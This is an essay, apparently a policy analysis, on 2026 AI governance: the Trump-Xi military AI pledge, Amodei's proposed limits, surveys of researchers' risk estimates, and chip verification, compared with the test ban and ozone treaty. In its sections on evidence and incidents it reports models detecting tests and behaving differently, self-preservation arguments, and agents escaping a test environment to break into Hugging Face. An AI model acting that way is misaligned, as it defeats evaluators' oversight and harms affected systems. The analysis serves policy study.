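Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen, China. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but not its definition. He still opposed global rules, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, as EconoTimes reports in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China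 Safety Coordination* (2026).

The most definite result concerned military uses of AI. Bessent said the next day that both leaders wanted people involved in any military decision that uses AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. He called this one of the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the pledge will work. Xi and Joe Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

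The pledge did not ease the competition between the two countries. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said the pledge had nothing to do with competition, and described American companies' lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

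### What Amodei asked Congress to do

By then politicians were tiring of AI executives. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) describes them as a growing political liability. Amodei nevertheless made a second appeal on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He outlined a law requiring companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside tests and audits, and give evaluators nearly the same access as employees. The other two parts of his proposal would limit the speed of self-improvement and the pace of frontier AI as a whole.

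The speed limit would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Without a wait, each model could start work on its successor at once, and each generation might arrive sooner than the last. However fast the models worked, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. The limit would give people time to test each generation, but it would not restrict how much more capable each one could be.

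Amodei also suggested that the government should have the power to block training or releases. He rejected a general pause as neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks, a small sacrifice, but one it made before any law required it.

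Other companies supported limits too. On the same day, Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI could surpass people. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before passing each threshold. VandeHei and Allen also report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely.

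Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to shut out small ones. He argued that big laboratories could afford the fixed costs of compliance, but the many businesses that adapt small models could not. The objection has some merit, because a company can believe in a danger and also profit from rules against it, as DuPont may have done with CFCs. But it applies much less to the waiting period, which would mostly restrict the large companies that use their own models to build new ones.

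In mid-September, ABC News reported that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act (*Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026). Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, later described the reception outside Anthropic as chilly. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new law.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

Also on 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that governments should agree on one principle, that people must always keep control of AI. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, and he wants its members to adopt a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he proposed four guardrails:

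- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Burnham's announcement is the clearest case in 2026 of expert advice reaching the head of a government. The AI Security Institute had described the risks to him in a letter, which he asked it to publish. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

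The experts were one of several influences on Burnham. He had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier. The week before, hackers had attacked Britain's work and pensions ministry, apparently with the help of AI. But the institute had been studying these dangers for three years, so he had specialists on hand. Hassabis endorsed his call the same day.

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs both the United States and China. Burnham has decided to seek international agreement before introducing a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This could leave Britain waiting for a government that rejects global rules. The first test is the G20 summit, which the United States will host in Miami in mid-December. The institute plans to publish details of new international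 standards for discussion before the summit.

In early December, the end-of-year deadline in the Global Call for AI Red Lines looked almost certain to pass without any enforceable prohibitions. The Finnish and Norwegian declaration does not include the United States or China, the two countries that lead in AI. Trump and Xi's pledge on military decisions involves both countries, but neither has said how it would be enforced. The Manchester Compact is still a proposal for 2027.

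### What moved Washington

Between July and December the Trump administration agreed to a channel with China for AI incidents, a voluntary accord with companies and a pledge on military decisions. It continued to oppose global rules and new laws. Historians waited decades to read Soviet files on Pugwash, and outsiders cannot yet read the American equivalents for 2026. Until they can, the best evidence of whether appeals influenced the administration is the order of events and how closely each agreement matches what someone had asked for.

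The evidence that scientists influenced Trump and Xi's Shenzhen pledge is weak. The Rome Declaration called for human control of nuclear weapons four months before the pledge, but the administration could have taken the idea from Biden's 2024 agreement. No document connects the declaration to the pledge as Khrushchev's letter to Kennedy connects the Pugwash "black boxes" to the test ban talks. The scientists may have affected opinion more broadly, though Trump publicly ridiculed their warnings.

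AI incidents more plausibly explain the channel with China. The two governments designed it for such incidents and agreed to it two months after a famous one, the attack on Hugging Face. Yet Trump had called the existential threat a hoax after that attack, so it had not convinced him that AI might end in catastrophe. Perhaps his officials worried that one country would mistake an attack by a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other. This is conjecture, but it would explain why they wanted a way to communicate but did not want limits on AI.

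The companies have the best claim to credit for the White House accord. Their leaders signed it 17 days after Amodei's first essay, and he later wrote that it recommended steps similar to his own proposal for evaluators. But they got very little from the government, since they could have taken every step in the accord on their own. The accord fits Sacks's view that companies could restrain themselves. Trump also had political reasons to hold the meeting, which came five weeks before the midterm elections. Rugaber and colleagues write that it was meant to address Americans' fears of AI, and that data centres had provoked opposition from both parties.

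Amodei had also asked for coordination with China alongside strict limits on chip exports, and the administration did both. He probably deserves little credit for either, because the United States had restricted chip exports to China since 2022, and Bessent was discussing the incident channel with Chinese officials about a week after the essay appeared.

Rivalry with China best explains the form of the agreements. Trump told the UN that whoever masters AI first will win. That view makes China the one country whose actions he cannot ignore, and it makes limits on American companies hard for him to accept. A bilateral channel suits it better than a global body, which would give other countries a say over American AI. But the rivalry was just as strong in 2025, so it does not explain why the agreements came in autumn 2026. The incidents probably help explain the timing.

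Scientists may have had more effect in Beijing, where participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety had presented their statements to senior officials. Xi's call at Shenzhen for coordination resembles what they had asked for. But as with Pugwash and the Soviet leaders, nobody has yet shown what Xi heard from the scientists or whether it changed his mind.

### The comparison with 1963

As in 1963, two rivals reached a narrow agreement after attempts at wider control had failed. The AI incident channel most resembles the direct line between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments agreed to set up in June 1963, several weeks before they signed the test ban. The line was meant to prevent misunderstandings in a crisis and did not restrict any weapons.

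The pledge on military decisions is closer to the test ban, because it prohibits something. Neither agreement restricted the rivals' main competition, which was to develop new warheads in 1963 and more capable AI models in 2026. But each country could check compliance with the test ban from outside the other's borders, whereas an American observer cannot easily tell whether a Chinese officer approved an attack or a machine launched it.

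The test ban also dealt with the fallout the public feared, whereas Trump and Xi's agreements do not restrict the development of the more powerful systems that AI scientists fear most.

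## Whether AI has the agreed evidence and independent scientists that earlier campaigns had

Any competent laboratory could measure the strontium-90 in a child's tooth or the ozone over Antarctica. Governments argued about what the numbers meant, but scientists who distrusted each other could check them. AI researchers have no agreed measure of danger. They have ability test scores, thresholds that companies set for themselves and incident counts, but none of these measures the catastrophe that advocates fear.

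### What AI tests can measure

One well-known test rates AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured by how long a human professional would take. Bengio and colleagues reported early in 2026 that AI agents could reliably finish some coding tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Agents soon passed that figure. The test shows how quickly AI is improving, but not how much danger each extra hour adds. Ozone scientists also struggled to calculate how much ozone a given amount of CFCs would destroy, but they could test the individual reactions in a laboratory. Nobody has a comparable way to calculate the chance of a disaster from a model's coding skill.

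Companies try to bridge this gap with thresholds, promising extra safeguards if tests show that a model could substantially help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Twelve companies published or updated such plans in 2025, but each wrote its own thresholds, and test results are often inconclusive. Several developers added safeguards that year because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. This uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but an unwilling government can reply that nobody has demonstrated a danger. Uplift studies, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help, would be harder to dismiss.

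Incident counts at least record things that have happened, but a rise may mean only that more people are using AI and that companies are disclosing more. So far, the counts include no instance of the event that advocates fear most.

Reliable evidence about AI is harder to get when models can recognise tests. Measuring ozone does not change it, but a model that recognises a test might hide a dangerous ability, or behave well only during the test. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. When Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's output often included remarks that it was in a test. Apollo concluded that its results were not reliable evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

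Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of 100 test scenarios. If it recognised 90 of them as tests and behaved well in all 90, it misbehaved in 1 of the 10 it took to be real. Its rate of misbehaviour in real use might then be closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent.

This is making tests less able to show that a model is safe, though they can still show that some models are dangerous. A model that writes working attack code in a test can write attack code, whether or not it detected the test. A government that wanted to restrict only the dangerous models would need tests to do both.

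The ozone scientists could check satellite readings against instruments on the ground. The nearest equivalent for AI is to read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, which helps only if that text accurately reflects how the model reaches its decisions.

Scientists have sometimes won restrictions without measurements of harm. The biologists at Asilomar accepted rules because of a conjectured danger, and American companies gave up CFC sprays before anyone had observed a loss of ozone. But the biologists mainly had to convince each other and a willing funder, and the replacements for CFC sprays were cheap. An administration that dislikes regulation is more likely to demand proof.

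Molina and Rowland could also offer a mechanism, a short series of reactions that a hostile chemist could check. The closest equivalent in AI is instrumental convergence, the argument that an AI system with almost any goal would have a reason to preserve itself, because it could not achieve the goal if it were switched off. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that 63 per cent had either never heard of the term or only heard of it.

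### What AI researchers believe

The best-known survey comes from AI Impacts, a research project that questions researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. In 2023, 2,778 of them took part. One version of a question asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

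A survey by University College London (UCL) seems to contradict this. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, to find out whether the few powerful voices in the public debate represented the field. Only 3.4 per cent of the 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk, compared with 10.6 per cent for malicious use and 8.8 per cent for misinformation. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, calls this a corrective to media hype about extinction.

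The two results are compatible, however, because the 5 per cent is an estimate of the danger and the 3.4 per cent is a share of researchers. Someone who sees a 5 per cent chance of extinction may still worry most about misinformation, because it is already happening. The UCL answers are also old. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) notes that the team collected them in the summer of 2024, before there were reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

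Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI society, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the AI Impacts questions assume an existential-risk perspective. He later served as a senior adviser to Bengio's report. AI Impacts defends its survey in its *FAQ*, pointing out that the invitations did not mention risk and that people who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent. It also says that 15 per cent of those invited took part, compared with 4 per cent for the UCL survey.

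That is a good answer to the charge that worried people skewed the sample, but it does not show that anyone can estimate such a probability well. Researchers' forecasts change with the wording of the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that their median dates for AI that could do most jobs and for the full automation of labour differed by more than 69 years.

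The answers also depend on who is asked. When researchers put nearly the same extinction question to the audience at a public event at Harvard, the average answer before the event was 50.5 per cent. The signatories of an open letter are a similarly selected group, so a long list of names is weak evidence of how many researchers would refuse to sign.

Respondents to more recent surveys sound more worried. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the 2024 answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, letting them read each other's anonymous reasons and revise their answers. On average, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations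 carried on as usual.

If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 per cent or more. They overlap, so the experts' figures imply a lower chance, though still a startling one. It is high partly because either a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion counts as a catastrophe, so advocates should not quote these figures as estimates of mass death.

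*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This finding is more useful to a campaign than an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, because it shows what researchers want done.

Field's survey, designed to find out why experts disagree, found two clusters of belief. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that it will have no goals of its own and that someone can always turn it off. Others see it as a potentially uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. Even so, 77 per cent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 43 per cent thought people generally overstate those risks, at least a fifth must have believed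 both.

Field suggests that many sceptics are sceptical because they are unfamiliar with research on AI safety, but the evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. Causation could run the other way, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. When Field gave participants short passages on AI risk, their opinions hardly changed. The survey was also small, and its response rate was about 10 per cent.

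### A normal technology or a near-term catastrophe

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the sceptical view its best-known name in 2025, when they called AI a "normal technology". In the strongest version of their case, a model may do brilliantly on tests and still have little power in the world, because hospitals, banks and armies adopt new tools slowly and only once they trust them. That leaves time to notice and correct problems. Some evidence supports this view. Agents are less dependable in real work than their test scores suggest, and doubts about their reliability have held back their use. On this view, most harm will come from how people use AI, which was also the subject of nearly a quarter of the answers to the UCL survey.

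People who expect a catastrophe soon reply that the most dangerous use of AI does not depend on how quickly customers adopt it. AI companies already use their own models to do AI research and to check the safety of other models. If AI improves faster than people can check it, a company could lose control of its systems before anyone outside noticed. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). If the loss were irreversible, waiting for visible damage would be a worse mistake than it was with CFCs.

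The normal technology view is persuasive about slow adoption in hospitals and banks. It is weaker for AI companies, where the developers are also the users and have strong reasons to adopt their own tools immediately. But that difference does not establish how likely a catastrophe is.

Company researchers' estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI vary widely. The sceptical mathematician Klainerman (2026) lists several in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 per cent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. The National Academy's forecasts of ozone loss also varied, but scientists could measure ozone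 loss and correct the forecasts through better laboratory work.

### Attempts to build a consensus

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) argues that AI researchers produce plenty of evidence, which Bengio's report summarises well, but have no process for working out what they agree on. Bommasani wants NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that more than 16,000 people attended in 2024, to provide one modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). IPCC authors argue in working groups until they agree, without voting. Where they cannot agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms and publish the dissent.

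Such a process might well find more agreement than the public quarrel suggests, as Field's survey did. But governments could disown its findings more easily than the IPCC's, because they nominate experts to the IPCC and help set its scope, and they have no such connection to NeurIPS. NeurIPS also depends heavily on AI companies for money, and many of their employees attend. Bommasani thinks the conference can manage this much as it handles conflicts of interest among people who review papers. That seems optimistic, because a question about AI companies would involve the employers of a large part of the field, and so many people could not step aside the way a reviewer does from one paper.

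Scientists and companies have agreed on a narrower subject. In May 2026 more than 100 people from 13 countries met to update the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for research on AI safety. The steering committee included all four founders of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Other contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes. No contributor is listed as a representative of the American government.

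The participants agreed that scientists need better ways to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and control them after release. They treated preparing society for failures as a separate task, because growing misuse had shown that prevention was not enough. They also agreed that testing is still immature and that some results have already been distorted because models detected that they were being tested.

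The Singapore Consensus leaves open most of what a hostile government would dispute. It excludes policy and treats risk thresholds and red lines as subjects for further research. It concentrates on areas where rivals could cooperate without giving up much, which helps explain why Chinese and American companies both took part. The participants mostly agreed on what they still needed to find out, whereas governments learned from the 1986 ozone assessment how much CFCs had built up in the air.

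### Who employs the experts

Most of the biologists who met in 1975 worked for public institutions, and most leading ozone scientists worked for universities or government agencies. CFC manufacturers paid for some ozone research but did not employ the people who raised the alarm. The weapons scientists are a closer match for today's AI experts. Many had helped build nuclear weapons or still advised the governments that owned them, so they knew things that outsiders did not, and critics questioned their loyalty. But they did not stand to get rich from a test ban, whereas many leading AI experts work for the companies they warn about, and some own shares in them.

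The favourable reading is that these people know more because they see models before the public does. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes him as insisting that this was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives often tone down their fears for the press. The post had more than 24 million views within days, and other employees then issued their own warnings. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent or more and calls it "ridiculously high". Amodei first called for a slowdown four days after Coxon's resignation.

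A skeptic could say that these warnings help the companies. An executive who says AI might end the world is also telling investors that it is powerful, and strict rules may keep out smaller competitors, as David Sacks argued. Safety researchers have an interest too, since their jobs depend on people taking the danger seriously.

The surveys show little sign that working for a company makes researchers exaggerate AI's risks. Karanam reports that academics and industry researchers were about equally likely to name existential risk. In Field's survey, people in industry were slightly more inclined than academics to think the risks were overstated, though few people from industry took part. But critics mainly suspect executives of exaggerating, and the surveys provide almost no evidence about them.

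A warning is more believable when the person giving it sacrifices something. Coxon gave up his job, and DuPont's change of mind about CFCs was convincing because the company also promised to stop making them. The AI executives who want a slowdown are still training and selling models while they wait for rules that would bind their competitors. They have a reason to wait, but waiting makes their warnings weaker evidence of what they believe.

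Independent scientists, by contrast, lack access. Joseph Rotblat could analyse the fallout from the Bravo test without American permission. A university researcher cannot examine an unreleased model unless the company agrees. Bommasani notes that there is very little evidence even on what people use the leading models for. Britain's AI Security Institute comes closest to having both independence and access, because it tests companies' models with public money. The American testing centre also works with the companies, but it has instructions to protect them from foreign regulation.

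### Whether the 2026 incidents were trigger events

The AI incidents of 2026 partly served as a trigger event. Scientists had warned that AI systems might escape human control, and this was no longer purely hypothetical after July, when OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Diplomats discussed the attack at the United Nations, and it probably helped persuade the United States and China to set up their channel for AI incidents.

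But Bravo and the ozone hole showed people the harm that scientists had warned about. Fallout had injured fishermen, and much of the ozone over Antarctica was gone. The break-in caused no known injuries and was at most an early step towards the catastrophe that AI scientists fear. To see it as a warning of extinction, an official must also accept that more capable agents will do the same on a far larger scale, and AI researchers disagree about that. The ozone hole was also much worse than forecast, which discredited people who had relied on the forecasts to argue for delay, whereas the break-in was much milder than what the most worried scientists had predicted.

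Officials can also explain the break-in as a failure of computer security. Two months earlier, the participants in Singapore had concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If that is also true of the break-in, the obvious remedy is better security, and limits on AI development look unnecessary. Changing winds were a similarly innocent explanation for the ozone hole, but scientists could test that explanation by flying instruments into the hole. Investigators of an AI incident, however, depend largely on the company's own records.

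Five months is too short to conclude that the incidents have failed to make governments act, since the test ban came nine years after Bravo. But further tests kept adding fallout in those years, and the ozone hole later came back every spring, so scientists always had new measurements to show. An AI company, by contrast, can fix the weakness that its agents exploited, and officials may then treat the next incident as a separate mistake.

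## Whether restraint on AI can be made cheap and checkable enough for states to accept

A government can believe scientists about a danger and still refuse to act, because restraint costs too much or it expects its rivals to cheat. The United States pushed hard for the ozone treaty in 1987. Ten years later, its Senate voted 95 to 0 against the kind of agreement that became the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) attributes the difference mainly to what each treaty would cost Americans and how much they would benefit.

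### What cutting CFCs was worth

The best official figures for CFCs come from the EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), which counted costs and benefits to the United States up to 2075.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits (billions of 1985 dollars) | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs (billions of 1985 dollars) | – | 21 | 21 |
| Ozone lost worldwide by 2075 | 50% | 27% | 2% |
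| Extra American deaths from skin cancer | 3.7 million | 2.5 million | 0.1 million |

Nearly all the benefit came from preventing deaths from skin cancer, which the agency valued at $3 million each. Even if no other country acted, cutting American use of CFCs would have brought benefits worth about 65 times the costs. On a less favourable estimate the costs came to $40 billion, but the benefits would still have exceeded them if the agency had exaggerated the benefits thirtyfold. When the agency valued each life at $2 million and gave much less weight to the future, it estimated that acting alone would bring benefits of $19 billion and costs of $5 billion.

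The EPA finished this analysis after governments had signed the treaty, and Sunstein concedes that the agency may have wanted the treaty to look good. But White House economists had reached a similar conclusion in 1987, and according to Sunstein, no systematic study from the period found the treaty to be against American interests.

The United States still needed a treaty, because other countries were using more CFCs every year and American cuts alone would only have delayed the loss of ozone. Sunstein cites projections that by 2100 the world would lose 50 per cent of its ozone with no controls, 49 per cent if only the United States made cuts, and about 1 per cent under the treaty.

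### How trade measures removed the reward for staying out

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a treaty has to get countries to join, get them to comply, and require them to change their behaviour substantially. Meeting only some of these requirements is easy. Nearly every country joined the 1992 climate convention, and all that joined complied, because it did not require anyone to cut emissions. The Delhi Declaration on AI won American and Chinese signatures on similar terms.

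Without trade measures, a country outside the ozone treaty could have benefited from the protection that others were paying for, while its factories sold CFCs to the countries that were cutting production. Economists call this shift of production to outsiders leakage. The treaty banned trade with non-members, which closed off those sales and threatened outsiders' own supply of the chemicals. The threat grew with each large producer that joined. In a June 2026 essay, Jehn writes that joining became "less a choice than a necessity".

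Threats to block imports often fail because carrying them out would hurt the country that makes them. Members of the ozone treaty had a reason to carry out their threat, since blocking imports would stop production from moving abroad. Barrett thinks this made the threat believable, and that members therefore never had to act on it.

He also admits that the starting conditions were unusually favourable. Ozone loss harmed every country, replacements for CFCs were fairly cheap, and the companies that made CFCs were the best placed to make the replacements. DeSombre (2000) calls the case "remarkably particular" in the subtitle of *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*.

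### When restraint on AI would pay

Nobody has figures for AI like the EPA's, but a simple example shows what they would have to establish. Suppose that a state holds back its most advanced AI. It gives up a gain, G, and lowers the chance of a catastrophic loss, C, by some amount, d. Restraint pays when

d × C > G

If a state must give up a gain of $500 billion to reduce the risk of a $100 trillion loss, a little less than the world produces in a year, restraint is worth the cost only if it lowers the chance of that loss by more than half a percentage point. A reduction of one percentage point is worth $1 trillion, twice what restraint costs, but a reduction of a tenth of a point is worth only $100 billion, so the state does better to carry on.

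These numbers are invented, but they show why a dispute about risk is also a dispute about cost. An official who puts d at one point and a colleague who puts it at a tenth of a point will disagree about restraint that costs $500 billion but agree about restraint that costs $50 billion. Advocates who find a cheaper form of restraint can therefore win over a sceptic who still thinks the danger is small. This does not work on someone who thinks the danger is a hoax, as Trump has called it, because restraint is not worth any cost if d is zero.

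When a state has a rival, d also depends on what the rival does. If the danger comes from whichever country builds the most advanced AI, one country stopping alone may barely reduce it. The table uses the same loss and gain as before and shows three ways the chance of catastrophe might depend on two states' choices.

| Situation | Risk if both race | Risk if one holds back | Risk if both hold back | Value of holding back while the rival races | Value of holding back when the rival does too |
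|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting alone pays | 3% | 2% | 1% | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Each waits for the other | 3% | 2.8% | 1% | $200 billion | $1.8 trillion |
| Each is tempted to cheat | 3% | 2.7% | 2.4% | $300 billion | $300 billion |

Holding back costs a state $500 billion in each of three cases. In the first, a state benefits from holding back even if it acts alone, as the United States did with CFCs. In the second, neither state wants to stop first, but each would stop if it knew that the other had, so reliable verification might be enough. In the third, both states would be $100 billion better off if they both held back, but either could gain another $200 billion by secretly racing. They would need a way to catch cheating and a penalty of more than $200 billion.

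Jehn, drawing on Barrett's later work on climate, explains that countries have good reason to stay on the safe side of a threshold together if they all know where it is. If they don't, each is inclined to assume that it is further off, which makes cheating more tempting. AI researchers cannot say how capable a system has to be before people lose control of it.

The table also leaves out what a state loses by falling behind. Suppose each state is waiting for the other, and one that stops alone would also lose $2 trillion worth of security and influence to its rival. Stopping is then worthwhile only if the state sees at least about a 64 per cent chance that its rival will stop too, compared with 19 per cent without that loss. A government that cares a great deal about winning, as the Trump administration does, will therefore demand much better verification.

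### Chips as a trade measure

A joint restriction on advanced AI chips would be the closest equivalent to the CFC trade measures. One proposal that Hatz reviewed is O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. Member countries would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits widely, and together deny chips and other essential inputs to countries that stayed out. Like the ozone treaty, the proposal combines limits with help for other countries and a penalty for not joining.

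The ozone treaty restricted trade with countries outside it, and a country could escape those restrictions by joining. The United States already restricts China's access to chips, but China cannot end these restrictions by limiting its own AI. The export controls may slow China down, but they don't reward it for restraint, and they give it a reason to make its own chips.

Trade measures would also miss most of what AI produces. Governments originally meant to restrict trade both in goods containing CFCs and in goods merely made with them, but experts found the second restriction impractical. Customs officers can find CFCs in an imported refrigerator, but a new drug or piece of software may contain nothing that shows which AI model helped design it.

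It is also hard to see who would use such a measure against the United States. Some of the chip industry's essential companies are in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which all rely on American military support.

### Whether AI has a substitute

The EPA's engineers worked out the cost of replacing CFCs for each use, from foam to hospital sterilisers. They found that a delay of a year or two in the new chemicals would add little to the cost if industries quickly began recycling CFCs and using less of them.

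The same exercise for AI would give mixed results. A narrow system that predicts the weather or the shape of a protein is useful and cannot plan a cyberattack. For a weather service, it may be a good substitute for a general model. But many customers buy general models because one model can do many jobs. Armies and AI laboratories want systems that can act and do research by themselves, and those abilities worry scientists most.

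Slower development postpones the benefit along with the danger, so it is not a substitute in the same sense, but it may be cheap. If a new generation of AI is worth $500 billion a year, a country that delays it by 90 days gives up about $123 billion. On the earlier figures, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by an eighth of a percentage point. The delay will lower that chance only if people use the time to find and fix problems, and a rival that doesn't wait can use the same time to catch up.

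A safer design that could do everything today's agents do would be the closest equivalent to the chemicals that replaced CFCs. The scientists who met in Singapore in May 2026 still listed building trustworthy systems among the problems they needed to solve. Even a successful design might not reduce the danger as much as they hope. Hatz describes Stafford and colleagues' model of technology races, in which spending on safety can increase the risk by encouraging rivals to deploy immature systems sooner.

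### DuPont and the AI companies

DuPont could support limits on CFCs because they were a small part of its business and it expected to replace them with products of its own. Google's parent company has other businesses, but OpenAI and Anthropic would have little to sell in the long run if they stopped developing frontier models. Both are asking for common limits while competing to build the next model and raising money from investors who expect it to be better than the last.

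The waiting period Amodei asks for would slow every company without taking away its product. A company may want common rules because it fears the danger or because it fears being undercut, and its request will look much the same either way. Sunstein considers DuPont's reasons for supporting limits on CFCs unclear even now, and suggests a mixture of public relations and commercial opportunity.

Critics such as David Sacks think the AI companies want rules that would give them an advantage over smaller competitors. The CFC rules show how a justified limit can favor established companies. When a government restricts supply, prices rise, and whoever has the right to produce collects the difference. The EPA estimated that these extra payments would total between $1.9 billion and $7.3 billion by 2000. If the agency gave quotas to existing producers based on past market share, those producers would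 keep the money and might delay CFC substitutes to prolong the gains. An auction would have sent the money to the Treasury, but it was unclear whether the agency had the legal power to hold one.

A limit on frontier AI could also benefit the companies already at the frontier, which could keep selling their current models with less fear that a newcomer would overtake them. The government could test these companies' motives by proposing limits that take away the extra profit, such as auctioned permits for large training runs, and seeing whether the companies still want them.

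### What outsiders can see

Any of these limits would need verification, and chips are the easiest part of AI to count. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined eight proposals for international agreements and asked which verification methods would fail first as breaking the rules took less computing power.

They expect governments could track new chips, at least for now. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost all of the most advanced chips, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. In the worst case, governments could halt production.

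Inside a registered data centre, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun part of a declared job to see whether the results match. If they still had doubts, they could have the chips switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect this part of the problem to be solvable too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six largely independent methods. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. According to the paper, states could eventually use these methods to check compliance with rules on AI work that needs thousands of high-end chips, but only after significant further research.

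In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) write that many of the best tools for verification are not yet feasible, and suggest that physical inspections could often replace them. Inspections would revive the objection that the Soviet Union raised to foreign inspectors during the test ban talks. A government that opens its best data centres to a rival's experts has to worry that they will steal its models.

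Chips already in use are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI searched permits, company documents and satellite images, and located facilities that hold about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large sites, so an intelligence agency could probably find many more. Epoch also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

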